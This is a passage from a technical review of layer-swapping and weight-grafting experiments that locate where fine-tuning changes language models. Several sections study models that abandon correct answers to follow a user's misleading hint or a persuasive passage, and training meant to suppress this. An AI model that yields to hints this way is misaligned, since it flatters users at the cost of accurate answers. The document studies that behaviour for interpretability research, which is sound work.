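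When the measurement is a single token, the missing hybrid takes only one more pass through the network. Generated text takes more compute, but two-way sweeps over it are feasible. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Wangjin Zhou (not the Zhou of the four-way comparison) and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects. At some learning rates, recognition collapsed within the first few updates and then recovered. The researchers built both hybrids at every cut for each of the first ten updates, more than 5,000 hybrids in total, and had each transcribe 5,000 recordings.

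Hybrids with pretrained lower layers and fine-tuned upper layers showed how many lower layers had to be restored before recognition returned. Hybrids with fine-tuned lower layers and pretrained upper layers showed the depth at which fine-tuned layers introduced the errors. The depth at which the two checkpoints were least compatible differed between models and from one update to the next in the same model, so testing a single checkpoint or model would have suggested a fixed location that the others do not share. By the tenth update, the curves were generally smoother. At the highest learning rate, where the models never properly recovered, no group of pretrained layers could restore recognition.

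Wang and colleagues read their curves by eye and do not calculate an interaction, although two full sweeps and the two original models supply all four values at every cut. Even with that calculation, C shows only that the upper layers depend on something below the cut. To find out which lower layers they depend on, one can keep the descendant's upper layers and add its lower layers a few at a time. A sweep from the top already does this, but each added layer also has its own effect. To separate that effect from the layer's contribution to what the upper layers do, one also has to add the same layer under the base model's upper layers.

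## Following a misleading hint: swaps tested against random layers

If swapping six layers changes a model's behaviour, those layers may carry the difference between the checkpoints, or swapping any six layers might have disturbed the model just as much. Swapping randomly chosen layers is a control that helps distinguish these cases. The code-model experiment, which located its change in the middle layers, had no such control. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used one to study models that give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They wrote down the pass criteria in advance, and the first round failed in one of their two models.

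### The effect of a hint

The test uses multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. The prompt then adds a hint toward a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and the size of the effect is the rise in that option's probability:

S = P(hinted option, with the hint) − P(hinted option, without the hint)

Gupta and colleagues followed S through the training stages of two assistants, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. On questions with mildly worded hints, the last stage, from DPO to RL, raised S by 0.075 in Tulu and 0.074 in OLMo. They made 13 such comparisons with other kinds of hints and larger versions of both assistants, and S rose in 12 of them. RL made hints more effective, but only by a few percentage points in most cases. The swaps have to explain this small increase.

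The researchers had already found a few attention heads that carry the hint to the answer. "Reader" heads attend mostly to the letter of the hinted option, while "writer" heads attend mostly to other tokens but have a large effect on the answer. In three of five models, resetting eight such heads to their states without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the answer changes, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. For the swap between DPO and RL, the researchers chose the six layers directly below the lowest reader head, which they call the middle band. These are layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo (both models have 32 layers, numbered from 0).

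### Swapping attention patterns instead of weights

An attention head first determines how much each earlier position j contributes to the current position i, and then adds up what those positions supply. If hⱼ is the state at position j (and leaving out a scaling constant),

aᵢⱼ ∝ exp(W_Q hᵢ · W_K hⱼ), with the aᵢⱼ for each i adding up to 1

outputᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V hⱼ

The numbers aᵢⱼ are the head's attention pattern. The query and key weights W_Q and W_K determine the pattern, while the value and output weights W_V and W_O determine what the head writes into the residual stream.

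Gupta and colleagues ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded their attention patterns. They then reran each checkpoint with the other's patterns in the six layers, at every head and position. The recipient kept its own values, output weights and MLPs. As a null test, they gave a checkpoint its own recorded patterns, and its logits matched those from a normal run to four decimal places.

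A pattern swap is a form of activation patching, so the donor's recorded patterns also contain the effects of all its lower layers. A weight swap would have put the donor's W_Q and W_K into the recipient, which would then have computed patterns from its own residual stream. If RL had changed only an MLP in layer 5, for example, attention in layers 10 to 15 could shift toward the hint even though their weights were the same in both checkpoints. Swapping those layers' patterns would then change the behaviour, but swapping their weights would have no effect.

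Attention patterns alone can have a large effect on an answer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch to a wrong option after reading a persuasive passage. The most influential head in their version of Llama 3 was head 24 in layer 17, which is also the main writer head for hints in Tulu. Restoring this head's full output from a run without the passage raised the probability of the correct option by 47 percentage points on average, and restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42 points. The head mostly copies the option it attends to, so redirecting its attention has nearly the same effect as replacing its whole output.

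### The control that failed

The swap's effect is the transferred share, which Gupta and colleagues call M. They measured it on questions they had not used to set up the experiment, 57 for Tulu and 54 for OLMo, in both directions:

| Layers whose patterns were exchanged | Tulu, two directions | OLMo, two directions |
|---|---|---|
| middle band | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| the three reader layers | −0.29 and −0.27 | 0.53 and 0.52 |
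| layer 17 (Tulu's main writer) | 0.68 and 0.64 | not a separate test |
| middle band and layer 17 | 0.88 and 0.89 | not a separate test |
| 20 random sets of six layers | all between −0.3 and 0.3 | all between −0.3 and 0.3 |

In OLMo, the main writer head is also a reader, so its layer is already one of the reader layers. Swapping the middle band left every answer correct when there was no hint, so general damage is unlikely. More surprisingly, Tulu's reader layers contain heads that attend to the hinted letter, yet swapping these layers' patterns made each checkpoint slightly less like the other. A head can take part in a behaviour even if it isn't where the two checkpoints differ.

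The random sets in the table come from the second round of controls. In the first round, the middle band had to transfer more than twice as much as the strongest control that contained no middle-band or reader layers. This rule did not exclude controls containing layer 17, the main writer layer, and two of the random sets in Tulu happened to include it. Those sets transferred 0.63 to 0.74, so the middle band would have had to transfer more than 1.48 to pass, and even a perfect transfer of 1 would have failed.

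The researchers reported the failure and wrote a new plan before running more controls. They drew 20 new sets of six layers for each model, this time avoiding the middle band, the reader layers and the main writer's layer. Testing each set in both directions gave 80 results, all between −0.3 and 0.3, which the researchers' rules count as no transfer. Ten sets from the first round that also lacked the relevant layers had given similar results, from −0.29 to 0.14.

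If the middle band were no different from a random set of six layers, its chance of beating all 20 others would be 1 in 21 for each model. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against the idea that any swap of this size would have the same effect. It can't show that the middle band matters more than layer 17, because the new random sets excluded layer 17 by design. In Tulu, they could contain only layers 0 to 9 and most of the layers from 19 upward. The experiment therefore supports a difference that passes through attention somewhere in the middle of the model, and it gives little sign that attention patterns near either end contribute much. Twenty sets also can't rule out rare exceptions. Even if one random set in ten had an effect above 0.3, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 20 did.

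The results were less clear for other kinds of hints. The researchers repeated the swap with an argument for a wrong option and with a misleading pattern in worked examples. Three of the four combinations of model and hint had a measurable gap, and the middle band transferred 0.48 to 0.78 of it. But a random set of layers in Tulu transferred 0.47, almost as much as the weakest of those results, which broke the rule that all controls must stay below 0.3. With eight random sets per model, 45 of 48 control results were below 0.3.

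Setting rules in advance made these failures visible. Without the first rule, the researchers could have removed the sets containing layer 17 and reported only the others. Gupta and colleagues list 13 preset rules that their results did not meet across the study's experiments. Their log has no external timestamps, so readers have to trust its dates. They also discovered layer 17's role using the same questions as in the later tests, so testing on new questions would be a stricter check.

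### A random control needs a comparable change

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows why matching the number of layers is not enough. They multiplied one checkpoint's attention to the hint by a constant factor, chosen so that its reader heads attended to the hinted letter as often as the other checkpoint's did. Applying the factor only in the middle band shifted behaviour by 75 to 99% of the difference between the checkpoints.

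In the control layers, however, no factor the researchers tried closed more than 43% of the gap in reader attention. If such a control doesn't affect the answers, the change may simply have been too small. The researchers therefore don't use this comparison to locate the behaviour change and rely on the pattern swap instead.

The pattern swap raises a similar question, because the two checkpoints' patterns may differ less in the random layers than in the middle band. This matters less if the aim is to find which of the actual differences between the checkpoints affect the answer, since layers that barely differ should have little effect. To rule out general disturbance, however, the random swaps should change the patterns about as much as the swap being tested. Reporting the size of each change next to its effect would let readers judge the result for either aim.

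### Two shares that add up to more than the whole

The middle band transferred 0.72 of the difference in Tulu and layer 17 transferred 0.68. Together they transferred 0.88, far less than the sum of 1.40. The overlap is

0.72 + 0.68 − 0.88 = 0.52

so about half of the difference between the checkpoints could come across through either part. In the other direction, the overlap is 0.73 + 0.64 − 0.89 = 0.48.

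Layer 17's share therefore depends on which other layers are swapped, as in the three-block example. Swapping it alone transfers 0.68, but swapping it in addition to the middle band adds only 0.16. Likewise, the middle band transfers 0.72 alone but adds only 0.20 once layer 17 has been swapped.

The likely explanation is that the two parts work in sequence. Giving the recipient the donor's patterns in layers 10 to 15 changes the residual stream that reaches layer 17, so layer 17 computes a pattern more like the donor's. Giving it the donor's layer-17 pattern directly supplies the result of that earlier computation while leaving layers 10 to 15 unchanged. Both swaps affect the answer through the same head, so their effects overlap even though the two parts do different jobs.

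Sun and colleagues tested a chain of this kind in their persuasion experiment. They patched the attention output of earlier layers, then repeated the patch while holding the patterns of the main heads at their old values. Holding the patterns fixed removed much of the patch's effect on the answer. Copying only the changed patterns into a fresh run, without the earlier patch, reproduced much of that effect.

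The same test could be run in Tulu by swapping the patterns of layers 10 to 15 while keeping layer 17's pattern as it was in the recipient. If the middle band's effect passes mainly through layer 17's pattern, the band's share should fall from 0.72 to near 0.20, the amount it adds when layer 17 already has the donor's pattern.

Queries and keys overlap in a similar way. Together they determine the whole pattern, so swapping both has the same effect as swapping the pattern. In Tulu, the donor's queries alone transferred 0.50 in one direction and its keys alone 0.45, for a sum of 0.95, compared with 0.72 for swapping both. The donor's values, used with the recipient's patterns, transferred 0.38, whereas Gupta and colleagues had expected less than 0.3. So the Tulu checkpoints differ in what these layers pass on as well as in what they attend to.

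### Copying the weights of the heads

The pattern swaps don't show whether training changed the reader and writer heads themselves. To test this, Gupta and colleagues compared base models with the assistants post-trained from them. They copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the assistant. If training had built hint-following into these weights, the assistant should then have followed fewer hints.

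The swaps barely changed how often the models followed the hint. On a fixed set of questions, Tulu after SFT chose the hinted option 80% of the time, and 81 to 82% of the time with the base weights. A small Gemma assistant went from 100% to between 95 and 99%. It started at 100% because the researchers had selected questions on which it followed the hint. Copying an entire attention layer also made little difference.

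A null result like this could also arise because the copying code doesn't work or because the measure is insensitive. The researchers therefore ran a positive control, a swap that ought to change the behaviour. They copied weights from the SFT model into the base model and tested it in the chat format:

| Model | Chooses the hinted option | Correct without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| base | 21% | 3% |
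| base with the SFT MLPs of layers 0 and 1 | 57% | 22% |
| base with SFT layers 0 to 11 | 90% | 72% |
| SFT | 80% | 74% |

Copied weights can therefore have a large effect in this setup, which makes the null result for the six heads informative. But the positive control copies many more weights than the null test, and in the opposite direction, so it does not show how small an effect the six-head test could have detected. The copied heads also still received their input from the assistant's other layers. The experiment suggests that the difference between the base model and the assistant does not lie in the query and output weights of these heads, but it does not rule out any other part of the network.

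The control hybrid, which has SFT layers only up to layer 11, answers almost as accurately as the full SFT model and follows hints more often. Evidently, the base model's upper layers can turn a hint into an answer when the lower layers give them suitable input. The base model rarely answers correctly in the chat format, so the early SFT layers may mainly help it handle that format. This fits the study's finding that most base models already follow hints in plain text.

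Which layers matter for hint-following in Tulu depends on the stage of training. Between the base model and SFT, the first 12 layers are enough to produce the behaviour in the chat format, and the MLPs of the first two already have a considerable effect. Between DPO and RL, most of the difference passes through attention in the middle layers. The two experiments use different measures, and one swaps weights while the other swaps patterns, so their percentages are not comparable. Still, it would be wrong to claim that the first layers of this model never matter.

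### Four blocks of a model trained to resist hints

The same researchers then used a weight swap to study training that makes models resist hints. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), they compared four methods of training Gemma-2-2B-it (26 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) to answer the same way with and without a hint. BCT trains the model to repeat the answers it gives without a hint. ACT trains it to match its internal states to those from the prompt without the hint, and AttCT does the same for its attention patterns. RMCT uses RL to make the model choose the hinted letter about as often with the hint as without it.

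To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues divided each model into four blocks: two before the known reader and writer heads, one containing them, and one after. They copied one block at a time from the trained model into the original, transferring all of its attention weights (query, key, value and output).

They ran the hybrids on questions that both models answer correctly without a hint and that the original gets wrong by following the hint. Let h be the share of these questions on which a model still chooses the hinted option. For the original, h is 1 by construction. The share of the trained model's fixes that a hybrid reproduces is then

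(1 − h(hybrid)) / (1 − h(trained))

which is the transferred share with the original model as recipient. For example, ACT stopped Llama from following the hint on 64 of the questions. The hybrid with only layers 0 to 8 from the trained model resisted on 47, which is 73%. Three of those 47 were questions on which the trained model itself still followed the hint, so the hybrid reproduced 44 of the 64 original fixes, or 69%. These are the shares for each block, without requiring the same questions:

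| Block | Llama: ACT | Llama: AttCT | Llama: BCT | Gemma: ACT | Gemma: AttCT | Gemma: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first (Llama 0–8, Gemma 0–6) | 73% | 72% | 71% | 49% | 60% | 49% |
| second (9–14, 7–12) | 70% | 70% | 72% | 51% | 60% | 71% |
| known heads (15–18, 13–18) | 11% | 14% | 28% | 38% | 18% | 29% |
| last (19–31, 19–25) | 8% | 7% | 25% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

For ACT and AttCT, each of the two blocks before the known heads reproduced 49 to 73% of the fixes, while the block after them reproduced at most 8%. The number of layers can't explain this difference, because Llama's last block is the largest, with 13 layers. The effective layers aren't all in the middle either, since Llama's first nine layers reproduced as many fixes as the next six. The Llama results come from one training run per method, while the Gemma results are averages over three.

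The known heads still function as they did before training. When the trained models followed a hint, resetting these heads to their states without the hint corrected 60 to 91% of the errors, much as in the original models. Training with ACT and AttCT seems to have weakened the signal that reaches these heads.

Looking only at the size of the weight changes would again have been misleading. In Gemma, ACT's larger changes to what the attention heads write were centred near layer 17, inside the block with the known heads. But each of the two blocks below layer 13 reproduced more fixes than that block did. The centre also depended on the training settings, and was near layer 10 at a lower learning rate.

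As in Tulu, the shares overlap. In Llama trained with ACT, the four blocks' shares add up to 162%. The first block reproduced 44 of the trained model's 64 fixes and the second reproduced 42, so at least 44 + 42 − 64 = 22 questions could be fixed by either block alone.

Part of this overlap comes from counting changed answers. An answer changes only when another option becomes more probable than the hinted one, so two blocks can each weaken the hint's effect enough to flip the same answer. Gupta and colleagues also measured how much of the fall in the hinted option's probability each block reproduced. By this measure, the four shares were 59, 58, 6 and 1%, a total of 124%. The ranking of the blocks stays the same, but the excess over 100% falls from 62 percentage points to 24.

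All these swaps insert trained blocks into the original model, so they don't test which blocks the trained model's fixes depend on. With so much overlap, putting the original first block back into the trained model might undo far fewer than 73% of its fixes.

### The exception, and a method the swap could not test

The researchers had predicted that in Llama the last block would reproduce less than 15% of the fixes for each method tested, but it reproduced 25% for BCT. The 95% interval runs from 15 to 36%, so the true value could be close to 15%, but the result is clearly higher than the 7 and 8% for the other two methods.

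BCT trains the model's output directly, which might give the upper layers more to learn. But in Gemma, BCT's last block reproduced only 3%. BCT also changed all four kinds of attention weight, while ACT and AttCT changed only the query and value weights, so the training objective isn't the only difference between the methods. Training the same set of weights with all three methods could separate these explanations.

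The fourth method, RMCT, is missing from the table because it also trained the MLPs and the output head. Copying all four blocks of attention weights would reproduce the trained model exactly for the other three methods, but for RMCT it would leave out part of what training changed. If copying a block of RMCT's attention weights had little effect, the fix might be in another block, in that block's own MLPs, or in the output head. Gupta and colleagues noticed this shortly after writing their prediction and withdrew RMCT from the analysis.

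RMCT was also the most effective method on Llama. It reduced the share of cases in which the model followed the kind of hint used in training from 55% to 4%, compared with 24% for ACT. The location of the strongest fix is therefore unknown. Finding it would require copying whole layers, including their MLPs, and testing the output head separately.

An experimenter can check for this problem before testing single blocks by copying every part included in the swap at once and comparing the result with the donor. If the two behave differently, the swap leaves out weights that matter, and 100% is not the right reference for the shares.

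### Merging can erase the change before the swap

The consistency-trained models store their changes in LoRA adapters, separate from the original weights. To make an ordinary checkpoint for stitching, developers usually merge the adapter by adding it to the original weights and saving the sum. Many checkpoints use bf16, a number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Singh (2026) explains in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, a study of models that control robots, that rounding always erases a change smaller than 1/512 of a weight. For a weight of 0.1, rounding erases any change below about 0.0002. Singh studies updates during training, but merging an adapter rounds in the same way.

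Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of a deliberately small adapter's update survived merging into a model with 120 billion parameters. Merging into bf16 changed only 2.6% of the affected weights. The surviving update was about a third of the original's overall size and pointed in a rather different direction. When they merged the same adapter into a more compressed version of the model, 93% of the update disappeared, and the layers stored with four bits per number did not change at all. Swapping those layers between the original and merged models would exchange identical weights, so it would have no effect however much the adapter had mattered there.

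Gupta and colleagues checked whether merging affected their own results. They required the merged and unmerged versions of a model to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and to differ by no more than two percentage points on any of three main results. Of 51 models, 48 failed. Most of the differences were small, but merging clearly weakened RMCT. In Gemma, the merged RMCT models followed hints of kinds not used in training about six points more often than the unmerged ones.

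The researchers therefore repeated the block swaps without merging. The location hardly changed. The last block of Llama reproduced 25, 8 and 7% of the fixes for BCT, ACT and AttCT, compared with 25, 5 and 9% after merging. The result could have been different with a smaller update or a coarser number format. The safest way to build such a hybrid is to keep the adapter separate and switch it on only in the chosen layers.

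## Newly learned facts: swapping weights at chosen tokens only

A hybrid of whole layers uses the donor's weights for every token of a text, so it can show how deep in the network a change lies, but not at which words it acts. Laubrock studied where it acts by copying states at selected positions. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) instead switched between two checkpoints while a model processed a single sentence, using fine-tuned weights at some tokens and pretrained weights at the others. They wanted to know where a model retrieves a fact it learned in fine-tuning, such as who starred with whom in a new film.

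### One sentence, token by token

One of the invented films in the training data is *Difficult Pair*, starring Tom Cruise and Josh Hartnett. A model fine-tuned on it should continue "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with" with "Josh". The pretrained model has no way of knowing this. Suppose we want the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and at the last word:

1. The program loads the fine-tuned weights into all layers and processes "Tom Cruise". Every layer saves its keys and values for these tokens in the attention cache.
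2. It restores the pretrained weights and processes "starred in a movie". Attention at these tokens draws on the saved keys and values for the name, which came from the fine-tuned weights.
3. It loads the fine-tuned weights again for "with". Attention now draws on a cache to which both checkpoints have contributed.
4. The output head turns the final state at "with" into probabilities for the next token.

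The weights of component c at token t are therefore

θ_c(t) = θ_c(fine-tuned) if γ_c(t) = 1, otherwise θ_c(pretrained)

where the experimenter sets γ to 0 or 1 for each component and each token. An ordinary hybrid is the special case in which γ is the same for all tokens. The mixed cache is not the error described earlier, where an experimenter pastes in a cache from another run, because this run computes every entry itself.

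### What a copied state leaves open

Nief and colleagues conclude that activation patching can't distinguish a component that extracts new information from one that passes it on. Suppose we copy the fine-tuned model's state at "with" from some middle layer into the pretrained model, which then answers "Josh". The fine-tuned weights may have looked up the partner while processing "with", or they may have added the partner to the state of "Cruise" several tokens earlier, so that attention only had to move it. The copied state contains the result in both cases. Copying a pretrained state into the fine-tuned model has a similar problem, because it erases everything earlier layers had put there, including what later layers needed for their own lookup.

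Grafting only at "with" does distinguish them. The state of "Cruise" then comes from weights that were never trained on the film, so if the model outputs "Josh", the fact must have come from the fine-tuned weights at the last token.

The objection is weaker for a graft at the actor's name. The name comes first in this sentence, so apart from any marker at the start of the text, no pretrained computation can affect it, and the fine-tuned weights compute the same keys and values for "Tom Cruise" as in a complete run of the fine-tuned model. We could get the same result with a form of activation patching, by copying those keys and values into the pretrained model's cache, as Loos and Eberle did. Grafting adds the experiment at the last token, where fine-tuned weights work on states that the fine-tuned model would not have produced.

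Grafting all layers at one token also doesn't show which of them supplied the fact. If a graft at "with" fails, the fine-tuned weights there may contain nothing about the film, or they may need a state at "Cruise" that fine-tuned layers have produced. The second possibility is the kind of dependence between layers that Zhou measured.

### Invented films and shuffled casts

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four small models: GPT-2 XL (48 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32), Gemma 1.1 2B (18) and Llama 3.2 1B (16). They made three datasets of 1,000 film records each. The first had real actors in invented films, the second had invented actors in invented films, and the third shuffled the casts of real films, so that the model had to overwrite facts it had already learned. They turned each dataset into about 10,000 training texts using ten templates, half of them short articles and half mostly questions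 and answers. The results were similar for all three datasets.

An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The researchers chose this lenient measure because an uncertain model often puts a common word such as "the" first. These are the results for sentences like the one about Tom Cruise:

| Tokens with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
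| first actor and last token | close to the fine-tuned model in all four |
| last token only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| first actor only | partial in some models, apparently strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| all except the last token | near zero in all but GPT-2 XL |
| all except the first actor and last token | near zero in all four |

Nief and colleagues call the route through the actor's name "enrichment" and the route through the last token "recall". They conclude that either can be sufficient and that at least one is necessary. This is true of the four models taken together, but not of each one. For this sentence, Gemma, Llama and Pythia needed fine-tuned weights at the last token, because their accuracy fell to near zero when that token alone had pretrained weights. Only GPT-2 XL still performed well in that condition.

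The top-5 measure also makes a single route look stronger than it is. The paper prints five randomly chosen Gemma predictions with only the last token grafted. The right name ranked first, second, fourth and fifth in four of them, and outside the top ten in the other. Those four count as correct, even though in one the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the right name, "Uta", less than 1%. Each route on its own did worse with stricter cutoffs. "Sufficient" here means that the fact visibly affects the output, though the model might still write a different name.

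In the example sentence, the last token is also the preposition that belongs to "starred". To test whether the position or the word matters, the researchers used a question whose answer begins "An actor named", and the last token was again decisive. They also tried sentences that mention the film. Grafting at the title alone was not enough, but grafting at both the title and the last token worked better than the last token alone in every model. Adding the title to a graft at the actor's name helped GPT-2 XL but made Gemma worse, so using more of the donor's weights doesn't always bring a model closer to the donor.

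The test sentences closely resemble the training templates, so the routes might not exist for ordinary text. Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rephrasings of each. Grafting at the first actor and the last token again came close to full performance, and grafting everywhere else did no better than the pretrained model. Each route alone was weaker than with the invented films. The single routes also weakened when the researchers trained on the invented films with a lower learning rate and mixed in ordinary text to limit forgetting. There is therefore better evidence that the two positions together are important than that one of them can be enough.

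### The components that supply the name

The next experiment divided the recall route into its components. It used the reversal curse, a known weakness of language models. A model that has only seen Tom Cruise named before Josh Hartnett usually can't answer when the question starts from Hartnett. The researchers trained a two-way model on both orders and a one-way model on a single order. Both were trained on the same kind of sentence, but only the two-way model had learned the fact in the direction tested. The researchers then grafted components of the two-way model into the one-way model at the last token.

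Swapping only the attention output matrix W_O and the feed-forward networks worked nearly as well as swapping the complete attention and feed-forward blocks. Most of the effect came from these components in the last quarter of the model (four layers in Llama). Leaving out W_O lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The recall route in GPT-2 XL and Pythia was too weak for the same analysis.

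Swapping the query, key and value weights made little difference, but retrieval may still need them. Both models had already learned to use attention for this kind of sentence, so its contribution cancels out, as shared changes did between the two code models. Nief and colleagues note that an earlier study that switched components off found attention more important than the feed-forward networks. Switching attention off also removes what the two models have in common, so both results can be correct.

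Another test combined three models: the pretrained one, a "task" model trained on films with other actors, and a "relation" model trained on the films in the test. The relation model supplied only W_O and the feed-forward networks in the upper half of the layers, and only at the last token. The task model supplied the rest of the attention there and the attention at the first actor's name. This combination reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. No weights used at the first actor's name had been trained on the tested pairs, so the partner's name must have come from the upper layers at the last token.

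These upper layers include the part of the stack that had almost no effect in Zheng and colleagues' code model. Fine-tuning on new facts therefore changes more than the middle layers, at least in Gemma and Llama.

### When removing a route changes nothing

Suppose enrichment in the lower and middle layers works well by itself, and so does recall in the upper layers. If we replace the upper layers with pretrained ones, the state of "Cruise" still contains the partner's name, and the pretrained layers can read it out. If we replace the lower layers instead, recall still finds the name. As with the redundant blocks in the made-up model, removing either mechanism alone would wrongly suggest that it doesn't matter.

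If enrichment alone achieves 90% of the full effect, removing recall reduces the effect by only 10 percentage points, even if recall alone would also achieve 90%. This reduction measures how much of the effect the rest of the model fails to produce without a component, not how much the component can produce alone.

Whether either of two routes seems to be enough, or both seem necessary, can depend on how the experimenter scores the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* describes four independent mechanisms of factual recall whose contributions to the right answer add up, though any one may be too weak alone. In a made-up example, enrichment and recall each add 3 logits to "Josh". If the name needs 2.5 logits to enter the top five, either route is enough, and the name stays there when one is removed. If it needs 5, both routes are necessary. Measured in logits, each route contributes half in both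 cases. An experimenter who finds no effect on accuracy should therefore check whether the logit of the right answer changed.

Models may have more than two routes to a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used repeated patching to look for minimal sets of layers that turn the representation of an entity into a fact about it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, they found several equivalent paths for the same fact, often skipping layers. Swapping a block of neighbouring layers could then interrupt one path and leave another intact. Their study concerns how a single model retrieves facts, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning installs a new fact along several paths, but it makes this plausible.

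A null result from removing layers is more convincing if inserting the same layers also has no effect, and if removing them together with other candidates has no more effect than removing the others alone. The code-model experiment meets this standard for large blocks because it covered all eight combinations. Gupta and colleagues' null result for six attention heads is less convincing, since other parts of the network may have compensated for the restored weights.

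### Searching for a small graft

Nief and colleagues took the idea of grafting from *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023). Panigrahi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of weights that would give a pretrained model a fine-tuned skill. They used RoBERTa, a model with about 100 million parameters, and 13 language tasks, such as recognizing the sentiment of a review. As in the film experiments, a mask γ determines which model supplies each part, but this mask has one entry per weight and is the same for all tokens, so the swap can't be limited to chosen positions. They started from the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, then adjusted γ by gradient descent to improve performance on the task.

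Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, retained at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task when the training data had 4,096 examples per class. Retained accuracy is measured from zero, so it is higher than the share of the gain that transferred. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the grafted one 84.7%. The graft therefore transferred 91% of the gain over the 50% expected from guessing. Grafts this small did much worse when they used the weights that had changed most instead of the set found by the search.

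For most tasks, the selected weights lay mainly in the middle layers. This is early support for the idea that middle layers contain what fine-tuning adds, but the search only had to find one set of weights that works. It favoured weights that had moved a lot, and if several sets can produce the same skill, a search with a different starting point might select weights in other layers. The search is also a kind of training, because it uses the task to choose a few thousand weights out of many millions, even though it gives no weight a new value.

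Whether a small graft exists depends on how the model was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues found small grafts after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they trained on a single task with AdamW, the optimizer that Nief and colleagues later used for their film models, no small graft performed well unless they added a penalty on the total change in the weights. When they trained on eight tasks at once with AdamW, small grafts worked without the penalty. Two models can therefore learn the same task equally well even if only one of them learns it through a change that fits into a few thousand weights.

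The study also finds that the weights that can learn a skill are not necessarily the ones that normally learn it. Training only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, gives nearly the accuracy of full fine-tuning. But when all weights are trained, transplanting the resulting biases alone does not transfer the skill.

### Rules that must be in place on time

The five-step translation study by Zhu and colleagues, which used the 406 hybrids described earlier, gives a more specific reason why knowledge ends up in particular layers. Before the model had memorised its rule tables, it read them from the prompt. The researchers changed ten of the rules that the text needed from one table and recorded the first layer at which the model's states changed. Changes to later tables showed up in later layers. Changing rules that the text didn't need had almost no effect, so the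 response depended on the content of the rules and not just on their place in the prompt.

The prompts used to test the hybrids still included the other four tables, so the trained layers had to supply only the missing rules. The group of layers that could do this ended at about the depth where the earlier model began reading the same table from the prompt. Training had apparently put each set of rules just before the point where it was needed for the translation.

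This may also explain why the location is so clear. Step three of the translation needs the output of step two, and step four can't start until step three is done, so rules for step three that only became available in the last layers would come too late. By contrast, the model can retrieve a co-star's name at any point from when it has read "Tom Cruise" to the last word before the answer, so more than one route is possible.

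## Two cases where hybrids locate little: near-identical and mismatched checkpoints

The five-step translation model suited stitching well, because it clearly failed without the missing rules and swapping in the right layers repaired it. Hybrids are less informative when the two checkpoints score almost the same on a test, because there is hardly any difference to locate. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem on general benchmarks in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Hybrids are also hard to interpret when training has changed one checkpoint so abruptly that its layers no longer work with the other's, as happened with Wang and colleagues' speech recognizers.

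### A change of three questions in a thousand

Zhao and colleagues compared base models with their SFT versions in the OLMo 2 family and in Mistral 7B. They replaced one block of layers at a time with the other checkpoint's version, in both directions. In OLMo 2 13B, which has 40 layers, replacing the first fifth lowered the score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, by 0.001. Replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They saw a similar inverted U on other benchmarks and suggest that what a model learns from SFT is mainly in its middle layers.

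The differences are too small to support this. The paper's other analyses use 100 or 1,000 test items, and it gives no number for the swaps. With 1,000 questions, the three effects amount to one, two and three answers. The rule of thumb from the code-model experiment gives a standard error, at a score near 50%, of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

which is five times the largest effect. The rule overstates the noise for two models that agree on nearly every question, so a fairer calculation counts only the answers that changed. If b answers went from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, then

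difference = (b − c) / N, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / N

A net gain of three answers is most convincing if b = 3 and c = 0, but even that would be very weak evidence, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. With 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, the score could only move in steps of 0.01, and none of the three effects could occur.

On the complete MMLU test, which has about 14,000 questions, a gain of 0.003 would mean 42 more correct answers. That gain would exceed two standard errors only if the swap had changed fewer than about 440 answers in total. For the loss of 0.001 to exceed two standard errors, the swap would have to have changed fewer than 50. Readers could check both conditions if b and c were reported for each hybrid.

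Tiny effects can be convincing if they recur often enough. Zhao and colleagues write that the trend holds across models and benchmarks, but also that replacing middle layers improves the score only occasionally. A count of how often replacing each fifth of the layers raised or lowered the score would show whether the pattern is more regular than expected by chance.

These benchmarks also barely separate the endpoints, and a larger test would not change that. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small effects to the similarity of the base and SFT models. If the endpoints differed by 0.01, a standard error of 0.016 in the score would become a standard error of 160 percentage points in the transferred share.

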